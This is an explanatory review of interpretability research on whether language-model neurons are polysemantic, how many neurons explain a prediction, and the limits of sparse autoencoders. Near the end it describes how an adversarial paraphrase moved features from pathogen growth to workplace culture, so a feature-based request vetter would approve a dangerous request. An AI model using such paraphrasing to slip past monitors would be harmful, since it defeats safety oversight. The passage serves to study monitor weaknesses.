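h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed version and x′ is the reconstruction. The network learns W and b. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

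The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can use W = (1, −1), which stores the difference between them. Positive values of h then stand for the first feature and negative values for the second.

| Features | h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

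The reconstruction is perfect unless both features are present, so whether sharing the dimension is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and both matter equally. The expected squared error from sharing the dimension is p²/3. A network that stores one feature and always guesses the average for the other has an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing therefore gives four times as much error if the features are always present (0.33 against 0.08), but about 19 times less if each is present 5% of the time (0.0008 against 0.016).

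Most features of text are rare in this sense, since few passages are about tennis or contain Hebrew. A language model could therefore benefit a lot from using the same neurons for several features.

These compressed layers have no nonlinearity, so they resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues also tried a version with a ReLU on the compressed layer, using ten features and five neurons. Some neurons represented a single feature and others represented several, sometimes within the same network, and sharing became more common as the features became rarer. The ReLU computed nothing useful in this version, which the researchers saw as a weakness, so they trained another kind of network to compute absolute values, a task that needs the ReLU. They found that it could do this in superposition too, but still thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real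 networks".

These networks tended to represent features that occur together in separate directions, and features that never occur together in shared ones. If language models do the same, a shared neuron should fire on things that rarely appear in the same passage, which would make its behavior look arbitrary to a reader.

### Shared neurons in small language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in real language models. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property of the text from the activations of at most k neurons. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

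Their clearest evidence comes from 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meanings differ from those of their parts. The researchers found many individual neurons that fired on a compound but not on either of its words in other combinations. On a larger corpus, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

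A later layer could still recover the right phrase by adding the activations of several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired on "social security". Each also fired on other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the three had few of those phrases in common. Suppose "social security" gives them activations of 3, 3 and 3, while another phrase gives 5, 0 and 1. The first neuron is more active on the other phrase, but the sum is higher for "social security", at 9 compared with 6. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other pair of tokens the researchers observed.

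They believe this is a main function of early layers. The weights are some evidence for this. In their theoretical model of superposition, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, and in the Pythia models this combination was strongest in the first quarter of the layers.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the researchers found neurons that seem monosemantic, meaning that they fire on one kind of input. One fires on the word "return" only in Go code. Another fires on French text, and setting its activation to zero hurt the model's predictions on French while barely affecting other languages. So this paper, which people often cite against using neurons as units of explanation, found that their usefulness varies with depth.

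Bricken and colleagues studied a smaller model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on its neuron activations and compared the resulting features with the neurons. One of the researchers scored both on a 14-point rubric without knowing which was which. The criteria included how well a hypothesis about the unit fit the text that activated it and the tokens it promoted. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the researcher couldn't form any hypothesis, while the median feature scored 12.

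A test using a language model gave a similar result. Claude read a description of a unit and predicted which tokens the unit makes more likely. Its predictions were correct 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One learned feature responds to Arabic script. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic among the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, and only in one passage. The neuron with activations most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone who looked only at neurons would have had little evidence that the model had anything devoted to Arabic.

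This comparison is strong evidence that learned features were easier to interpret than neurons in that model, but much weaker evidence about large models. The layer had only 512 neurons to represent English dialogue, academic citations, web requests, Korean and everything else in a broad corpus, which made it unusually likely that unrelated features would share neurons. The sample was also small, at 162 features and neurons.

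The older view that neurons are polysemantic is still common. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) calls the assumption of one concept per neuron flawed. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic took polysemantic neurons and superposition as their starting point in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature involves at least one neuron, some neurons must be involved in several features. But a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons, and the cause affects what researchers should do about it.

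A network might have fewer features than neurons but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports evidence of this kind from AlexNet, an early image classifier. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, explained AlexNet more completely than neurons did, and people found them easier to understand. This counts against using neurons as units of explanation, but it isn't evidence of superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than neurons.

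The network could also build a concept from several neurons that each have a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A model could represent living female soccer players by combining these with a soccer neuron. A probe using one neuron would then do badly and a probe using all three would do well, but we would expect the same result from superposition.

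Bricken and colleagues give a third cause, using a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The model sees four equally likely contexts, A to D, and each has its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two. The average losses are

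fires on A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires on A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favors the neuron with two unrelated triggers, even without superposition. The researchers had tried training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but many of the neurons were still hard to interpret.

Finally, the inputs may have something in common that the researcher missed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responded to a V shape that both contain. If so, the neuron responded to a single pattern, and only its description needed correcting.

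### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata now rejects the case for superposition, which he helped to build. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image model seemed to spread information about cars across a set of dog neurons. They thought that later neurons would recombine the information. He says that no later neuron does, and that he knows of no other published circuit that fits the idea.

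Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image classifier that contains the circuit. Researchers who first studied it could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If the problem had been too many features for too few neurons, a change that added no neurons should not have solved it.

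This is a good argument about InceptionV1, but it may not apply to language models. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels (the units Cammarata calls neurons), and the model has to distinguish about 1,000 categories, so it had little need to share neurons between them. A language model has to make far more distinctions than it has neurons in a layer.

Cammarata also trained the improved network at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had several neurons for them. This evidence is less decisive, because Elhage and colleagues also found that a network with limited capacity may merge features that occur together into a broader one.

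For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many also have minor offshoots, and another 7% or so do two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in larger models, including Kimi K3. By contrast, he started OpenAI's 2023 project and puts its share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% on its most generous measure.

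He explains most of the remaining polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one feature during training, then adds related features, which lead to further ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to both "iy" and "do it yourself" by chance.

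Under this account, a neuron's jobs should form a chain in which each link makes sense. But a determined reader can connect almost any two things in a few steps. To check for this, researchers could mix real sets of jobs with sets assembled from different neurons, then ask raters who don't know which is which whether the jobs in each set are related. Records from training would be better evidence, because they could show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself".

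Even if the chain were true, a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". The chain would help explain how the neuron came to fire on both, but a description of the neuron would still have to include every kind of input it fires on.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and gives several reasons not to rely on the 90% figure. It changes with how many weak activations one includes, how deep the layer is, and what one counts as a single thing. His Titanic neuron, for example, responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one must also choose whether closely related idioms in two languages count as a single thing. He puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% when looking only at strong activations, but says this estimate comes from relatively small samples.

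He also thinks some apparently unrelated functions are artifacts of his tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to fire on text unrelated to ships because the tool examined only earlier words, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues classify a neuron's firings by how the model uses the neuron, to try to avoid arguments about which texts resemble each other. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then group firings with similar circuits, and each group is a mode, or computational role.

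A neuron that fires on tennis scores and on election results has one mode if, in both cases, neurons for contests drive it and later neurons use it to predict another number. A neuron that fires on the word "python" would have two modes if it worked with snake neurons in one passage and programming neurons in another.

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. When a neuron had more than one important mode, it had only a few. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

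Weighting modes by their effect makes sense for explaining ordinary text. If one mode accounts for 95% of a neuron's effect, describing it explains most of what the neuron does. But a person looking for a rare behavior may care mainly about the remaining 5%. The number of modes also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, just as ADAG's groups depended on how many groups a person asked for.

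Grouping by circuit needs a control, because the method or the text can produce orderly results, as happened with random directions in BERT. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random-direction baselines. A random direction mixes many neurons, and the architecture gives no reason to expect it to have one role. If random directions also tended to have one dominant mode, finding the same in neurons would reveal little about them. The gap between neurons and random directions is therefore more informative than the share of neurons with one mode.

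Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raises another difficulty because it is a mixture of experts, so each expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how much this matters in two other mixture-of-experts models. The expert neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, which made the neurons look selective. The neurons looked almost as selective when the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens.

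They had not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on the token it receives, so the effect there may be smaller. The check also concerns the tokens that activate a neuron, while Tigges and colleagues count circuits. Routing doesn't affect Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B because that model has no router.

### One output in unrelated contexts

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, which can change whether a neuron seems usable as a unit of explanation. Their "John" neuron promotes that name in prompts about both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. Although the neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, its output only adds "John".

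In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Context determines when the neuron adds its vector, but does not change the vector.

That one vector could still contain several unrelated concepts. A neuron that promoted both "John" and "copper" every time it fired would be hard to use even if its triggers were clear. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

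That figure depends on the J-lens, whose readouts can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text corrupt the average, and their improved version also filters out spurious tokens. Noise could make a clean output look mixed or hide a second concept.

This result seems to conflict with that of Avrahamy and colleagues, who split output vectors into separable channels. Both can be right if most of a neuron's channels are related to each other, or if one channel is much stronger than the rest. Reading the most prominent tokens would then reveal one concept, while separating the channels would reveal several.

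Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and report that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of them. Earlier work had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate a neuron in layer 10 to one in layer 25. If Shone and Dunlap's result holds in other models, researchers can compare neurons from different layers without first translating between the layers' representations.

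Finally, they found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, as one would expect from the backup routes seen in the ablation studies. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. On this view, no single neuron stores a fact such as the authorship of a Gospel, but a reader can still follow the several paths by which the model recalls it.

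This result is less impressive if neurons easily count as related to a prompt. On a prompt about the Bible, many active neurons probably have something to do with religion or names, whether or not they help produce the answer. One could measure this by asking raters to choose, from a list of similar facts, the one that matches each set of neurons.

A direction also may not always have one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he adds it. He also trained two vectors that each steer for one task but together steer for an unrelated one. He optimized the vectors to produce these effects, so the results show that such effects are possible, not that they are common. Neurons may have more consistent effects at ordinary strengths. In the experiments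 by Ahmad and colleagues, most later units responded to a neuron roughly in proportion to its activation, as long as the activation stayed within its natural range. Interpreting a neuron's output vector as a concept is therefore safer when the activation is within that range than when it is pushed outside it.

### Where the compression happens

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) says she believes that typical transformers compress many features into the residual stream, roughly as the toy models do, but not into their feed-forward neurons. Her claim covers well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress features anywhere.

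One of her four reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the feed-forward layers do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons, while the stream has 4,096 dimensions. The model's 458,752 neurons all write to that same stream, which makes 112 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had one meaning, their outputs would have to overlap.

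Two of Linsefors's other reasons are about noise. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, and she argues that superposition in both the residual stream and the neurons would cause too much interference. A network could use some of its capacity to correct the errors, but she thinks this would probably lose more than it gained.

Her remaining reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into subcomponents. It finds fewer live subcomponents in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons, as one would expect if neurons aren't doing several jobs each. This inference depends on VPD finding all the subcomponents that matter.

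Work on toy models gives her some support. Researchers had thought that one model computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's surprisingly good performance to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and reports that the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed. That rules out one apparent example of a network computing more functions than it has neurons, but the absolute-value networks of Elhage and colleagues are still an example.

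The "social security" neurons are harder to reconcile with Linsefors's view. Gurnee and colleagues measured activations after the nonlinearity, where she expects no superposition, and found that the model could identify a phrase only by combining neurons with many unrelated triggers. They found this in early layers, and word pairs are especially suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given token. Her view could still hold for most of a network, even if it fails in the layers that assemble words.

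Language models store more facts than they have neurons, but this is compatible with her position if a model can combine several neurons to represent a fact. For example, ten neurons that each encode the answer to a different yes-or-no question about a person could distinguish 1,024 kinds of people, and each neuron would still have one meaning.

Compression in the residual stream could also explain why some neurons are easy to interpret at high activations but hard to interpret at low ones, though this is only a hypothesis. Suppose an ungated neuron's input weights match the direction for tennis, and the direction for opera overlaps with it slightly, with a dot product of 0.1. Tennis at full strength gives the neuron an input of 1, and opera gives it 0.1. The neuron would then fire strongly on tennis and weakly on opera because the crowded stream makes their directions overlap, even though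 detecting opera is not part of its function.

### What each study counts

The studies reach different verdicts partly because they count different things.

| Work | What it counts | Which firings |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Kinds of text that make a neuron fire | All strengths |
| Bricken and colleagues | Whether one hypothesis fits the text and the promoted tokens | Eleven equal ranges from zero to the maximum |
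| Cammarata | Jobs of each pole | Mainly strong ones, with no fixed threshold |
| Tigges and colleagues | Kinds of circuit, weighted by their effect | Mainly strong ones |
| Shone and Dunlap | Concepts that a neuron adds at once | A sample of cases |

The largest difference is between inputs and outputs. Both verdicts on the "John" neuron are true, and they suit different purposes. The neuron's output is enough to explain why the model produced "John", but someone using the neuron to detect text about password cracking also needs to know that it fires on text about the Gospel.

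Differences in activation strength probably explain less of the gap between the 2023 and 2026 results than they appear to. Bricken and colleagues deliberately included weak activations, because many neurons look clean only at the top of their range, while Tigges and colleagues concentrate on activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But Bricken's ranges are based on activation values, not percentiles. If a neuron's maximum activation is 11 and its 97th percentile is 1, ten of Bricken's eleven ranges lie entirely above the 97th percentile, because strong activations are rare but cover most of the scale. If the neurons in the one-layer model had a similar distribution, most of the ranges that the annotator saw were "strong" by the newer standard, and the median neuron still scored 0. In that case, much of the gap must come from differences in the models, the tools or the judges.

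The last difference is what counts as one concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings, so whether the neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "titles and headings" is a single concept. Their French neuron also fires on French names in English text. They point out that proving a neuron detects French would require defining French exactly and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions.

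Inspecting the neuron cannot settle such cases, because the answer depends on how people divide the world into concepts. Tigges and colleagues make a similar point, which is partly why they count circuits. A more practical standard is whether a short description lets someone predict the neuron's behavior on new text. A broad concept meets this standard if the neuron fires on every instance of it, and a list of three unrelated triggers meets it if the list is complete.

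The disagreement about early layers is about evidence as well as definitions. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons there that fired on large numbers of unrelated phrases, while Cammarata reports that few poles in Qwen3-32B are still unexplained. The models differ in size and design, and Qwen's neurons are gated, which lets them be more selective. Repeating the compound-word tests on the early layers of Qwen3-32B would show whether modern models no longer have this problem or the newer tools fail to detect it.

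### Interests and outside checks

Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if people believe that models are easy to understand. That doesn't make its results wrong, and Cammarata withdraws several of his own best-known findings in his essay. But he also coauthored the paper by Tigges and colleagues, so neither Goodfire work is an independent check on the other.

The work at Anthropic is a better check because much of the case for learned features had come from researchers there. Shone and Dunlap support using neurons as units of explanation on more limited grounds. They claim only that neurons rarely add unrelated concepts at once, not that most neurons have one kind of trigger. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found before Cammarata's essay also support this use of neurons.

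Other researchers have objected to the essay's broader message. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, regards it as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, wrote that the essay gives people an unrealistic view of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's objection could hold even if the 90% estimate is correct, because knowing one job for each neuron would not explain how millions of them work together.

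In late November 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labeling study to test the 90% estimate. The most useful version would have raters score neurons and random directions without knowing which was which. It would also define in advance what counts as one job and report results for strong and weak activations separately.

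## How much of a larger model neurons explain

Even if every neuron had one clear function, a full explanation of a prediction could be too long for anyone to read. Its length depends on how many neurons matter at the same time, and that number may change as models grow. Goodfire measured this number in one model, and inneratom-ai then repeated the measurement in 23.

### The sparsity test

At each token, a program keeps the activations with the largest absolute values in every layer and sets the rest to zero. It then measures how much the model's loss rises on ordinary text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

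Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations of 6, −4, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the test keeps only the two strongest. The layer's output is then 6v₁ − 4v₂ instead of a sum of six terms. If the same cut in every layer barely changes the predictions, the weak activations contributed little to them.

In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that the router picks for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 and zeroed the other 92.2%, leaving the shared expert untouched, the loss rose by 2.9%.

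If the loss starts at 2.0, a 2.9% rise brings it to 2.058 and lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Differences in loss this small can separate quite different models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the feed-forward layers and the number of neurons that could be active. Their fitted formula implies that halving the width raises the loss by about 2.7%, which is close to the 2.9% rise here, though the comparison is loose because their models are tiny.

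The test may also overstate how many neurons a model needs. The scale of a neuron's activations is arbitrary, so ranking neurons by activation alone can discard one with a small activation and a long output vector while keeping one with a large activation and a short output vector. Ranking by activation times the length of the output vector would avoid this.

### More neurons per token in larger models

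inneratom-ai turned the test around. They fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep. Their 23 open models range from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and six of them are mixtures of experts.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The other families show the same pattern over narrower ranges of size.

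| Family | Sizes | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

At ten seconds a neuron, a person would need about 39 hours to read descriptions of the neurons behind one token in the smallest Gemma model, and 794 hours in the largest. For longer passages, reading time would grow more slowly than the number of tokens, because many neurons would recur. In the largest model it would never exceed about 3,700 hours, which is enough to read the descriptions of all its roughly 1.3 million neurons once. The reader would still have to work out what each neuron contributed at each token.

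These counts are far above the 200 or so neurons that were enough for a grammar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, because the sparsity test is more demanding. It sets the other neurons to zero and requires the remaining ones to preserve the model's whole prediction on any kind of text. The grammar circuit only had to preserve the difference between two verb forms, such as "have" and "has", with every other neuron held at its average, so it could leave out most of what the model was doing at that token.

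Setting the budget as a percentage of the loss may also explain part of the increase. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9% is a smaller absolute amount. The loss can rise by 0.087 if it starts at 3.0, but by only 0.058 if it starts at 2.0. The larger model also has finer distinctions to preserve. A useful test would be to count the neurons that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma needs to match the intact 270-million-parameter one. If it needs fewer than 14,000, predictions of a given quality are easier to explain in the larger model, and the extra neurons go toward better predictions.

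Individual neurons could become more specific at the same time, as they did in the image models that Cammarata retrained. A list of 286,000 precise neurons might be more informative than a list of 14,000 vague ones, but it would be about twenty times as long.

Independent work supports the finding that the share falls. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Instead of keeping a fixed number of neurons, they kept the fewest whose absolute activations add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total. This rule keeps more neurons when the activity is spread out. In the six-neuron example, the absolute values add up to 11.1, and two neurons are enough to reach 90%. If all six had an activation of 2, reaching 90% would take all six.

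Szatkowski and colleagues then looked for the "critical sparsity", the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks. It tended to rise with model size, although size alone did not determine it. Larger models also needed a smaller fraction of the total activation, and the paper describes a growing "long tail" of neurons that contribute little. The aim was to make models run faster, which depends mostly on the share of neurons needed, but a person trying to understand a prediction also has to consider how many neurons that share represents.

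### Experts and routers

The 92.2% from Goodfire's test applies only to the experts that the router picked. Once the shared expert is counted, inneratom-ai calculate, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The figure implies a shared expert of roughly 512 neurons:

(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

When the shared expert's neurons were ranked together with the others, 12% of the neurons had to be kept to stay within the same budget. So 12% is the better figure to compare with other models. It is about one and a half times the 7.8% that Goodfire kept, but well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma model.

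In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses which tokens each expert receives, which can make the expert's neurons look more specific than they are. For example, a neuron might fire on any capitalized word, but if the router sends its expert only tokens from Python code, the neuron's strongest activations will all fall on names like "DataFrame". A reader will then take it for a neuron about Python classes. As the previous section explained, inneratom-ai's comparison with ordinary clustering suggests that this sorting produces much of the apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models, though perhaps not in Goodfire's.

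A full explanation of a mixture-of-experts model would also have to cover the router, because a neuron's description doesn't explain why the router sent the token to that neuron's expert. The mixture-of-experts design also doesn't stop the number of neurons needed per token from growing with model size. The larger of two Granite mixture-of-experts models needed more neurons per token, mostly because it has more layers.

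The experts seem to behave much like ordinary feed-forward layers. Szatkowski and colleagues examined Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer for each token, and found that the experts tolerate about as much sparsity as dense models, if not more. Some experts tolerated much more than others in the same layer.

### What a small rise in loss can hide

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy, or are hard for reasons that have nothing to do with ability, such as an unguessable name. An average over them says little about a rare skill. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on the model carrying out a difficult step of reasoning. The intact model gives the correct token a probability of 61% in those cases, for a loss of 0.5. After the cut, the probability is 0.7%, for a loss of 5. The ability is gone, but the average loss has risen by only

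(5 − 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.0045

With a starting loss of 2.0, that is 0.2%. The 2.9% budget could cover the destruction of a dozen abilities like this one.

Errors also accumulate over long answers. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, that falls to 0.7%. A cut that seems harmless when the model predicts one token of existing text could therefore make it fail at writing a long proof.

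Some evidence suggests that the tolerable cut, or critical sparsity, depends on the task. When Szatkowski and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 3, it varied substantially between tasks, with only a loose tendency for easier tasks to tolerate more. They also published figures by task for LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, which fills in a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The limit was 83% on a test of physical common sense and 51% on one about what pronouns refer to. The average was 68%, and cutting that much would exceed the limit on at least four tasks, including a set of graduate-level science questions.

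They also compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons at length before answering. The reasoning version deteriorated slightly less on school mathematics, and moderate sparsity even improved its score on a test of truthfulness, but it deteriorated faster than the ordinary version on a test of general knowledge. Zeroing more activations tended to make its answers longer, until they ran past the length limit. Average loss on existing text doesn't capture that kind of damage, because the model doesn't write anything during the measurement.

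Goodfire may have met the same problem. The paper by Tigges and colleagues has a section titled "Restoring reasoning with double-negative activations", which implies that removing weak activations harmed reasoning. "Double-negative" presumably refers to activations that occur when a neuron's gate and up values are both negative. These are usually weak, so a test that ranks neurons by activation strength would discard most of them. If they matter for reasoning, the strongest activations are a poor guide to which neurons matter for a hard task.

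Reporting accuracy on each of many tasks, including some that require the model to write long answers, would be a better test than a single loss figure. It would also show which abilities depend on weak activations. Descriptions based on strong activations are least likely to explain these abilities.

### Attention, interactions and long plans

The sparsity test changes only feed-forward neurons and leaves attention intact, so a small set of neurons can pass it even when attention performs much of the computation.

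In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which made it possible to follow individual connections, and traced three circuits in full. One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer respond to the opening mark. The first is positive on both single and double quotes, and the second is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where the model needs it. Accurate descriptions of the two neurons could still omit this copying step.

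A second circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. The mechanism Gao and colleagues describe consists of two attention heads and no neurons.

The third circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and it again relies mainly on attention. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose each open bracket contributes 1. In ten tokens, two brackets average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets in forty tokens average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the complete model. It also occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This is about as good as an explanation gets, because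 it revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for and that neuron descriptions would not have revealed.

Each of these circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked them because they looked simple.

Describing neurons individually also leaves out how they interact. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the activations of two earlier neurons and both equal 0.6. Its activation is 0.2. Removing either earlier neuron reduces it to zero, so each seems responsible for the full 0.2. Adding their separate effects gives 0.4, twice the actual activation, so one also has to know how they combine. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma needs on a token form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but descriptions of individual neurons don't show which ones do.

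According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, which suggests that combinations do matter. Planning a week of software work probably involves far more neurons than recalling who wrote a Gospel.

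Long plans are even harder to explain with neurons because each activation belongs to a single token. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning at 286,000 neurons per token uses about 1.4 billion activations that pass the sparsity test. Each step depends on earlier ones mostly through the text the model has already written and the information that attention retrieves from earlier positions. An intention that the model forms at token 200 and carries out at token 4,000 need not appear in any neuron's activation at the tokens in between.

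In the reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters suggests judging an explanation by whether it tells you more about the model's behavior than reading the prompt does. Neurons can meet this standard on a short factual question by revealing a step, such as Texas, that the model never writes. The standard is harder to meet for long work, because the model's written reasoning already tells a reader much about its behavior. Neurons would need to add something the text leaves out, such as a reason for a choice that differs from the reason the model gave.

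### Why learned replacements don't remove the difficulty

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe each token with far fewer units than neurons do. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call them "interpretable replacement networks" and argue that returning to them replaces one problem with another. An interpretation of a replacement network is a claim about that network. It holds for the original model only if both compute the same thing, and researchers mostly check that on ordinary text.

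Ladner and Althoff tested how much rewording the input changes which features are most active. They listed the 20 most active features before and after an adversarial paraphrase, then divided the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists that share 11 features, for example, score 11/29, or 0.38. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average score of 0.37 across layers, so nearly half the top features changed. Rewriting the whole sentence gave 0.13. The top features of a transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B changed less, with scores of 0.64 for the synonym and 0.35 for the full rewrite.

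In the main example, the top features for one sentence concern growing a pathogen, but after a slight paraphrase they concern workplace culture. Someone who used those features to vet requests would refuse the first version and approve the second, although both mean the same thing.

Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's top prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful replacement ought to change when the model does. To separate the model's instability from the replacement's, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which proves a limit on how far the replacement's output can be from the model's for every input in a defined neighborhood. In GPT-2, the gap grew so much in later layers that they doubt the features there can be interpreted meaningfully. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the proven limit in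 mind lowered that limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive a paraphrase.

Their argument doesn't apply directly to neurons, which are part of the model and so can't be unfaithful to it. But a neuron-level explanation could change with the wording of the prompt, and the paper doesn't test that. Running the same comparison on the 20 neurons with the highest attribution scores would be straightforward. If the neurons changed as much as the features did, a description of the model's behavior on one prompt would be of little use for a reworded one.

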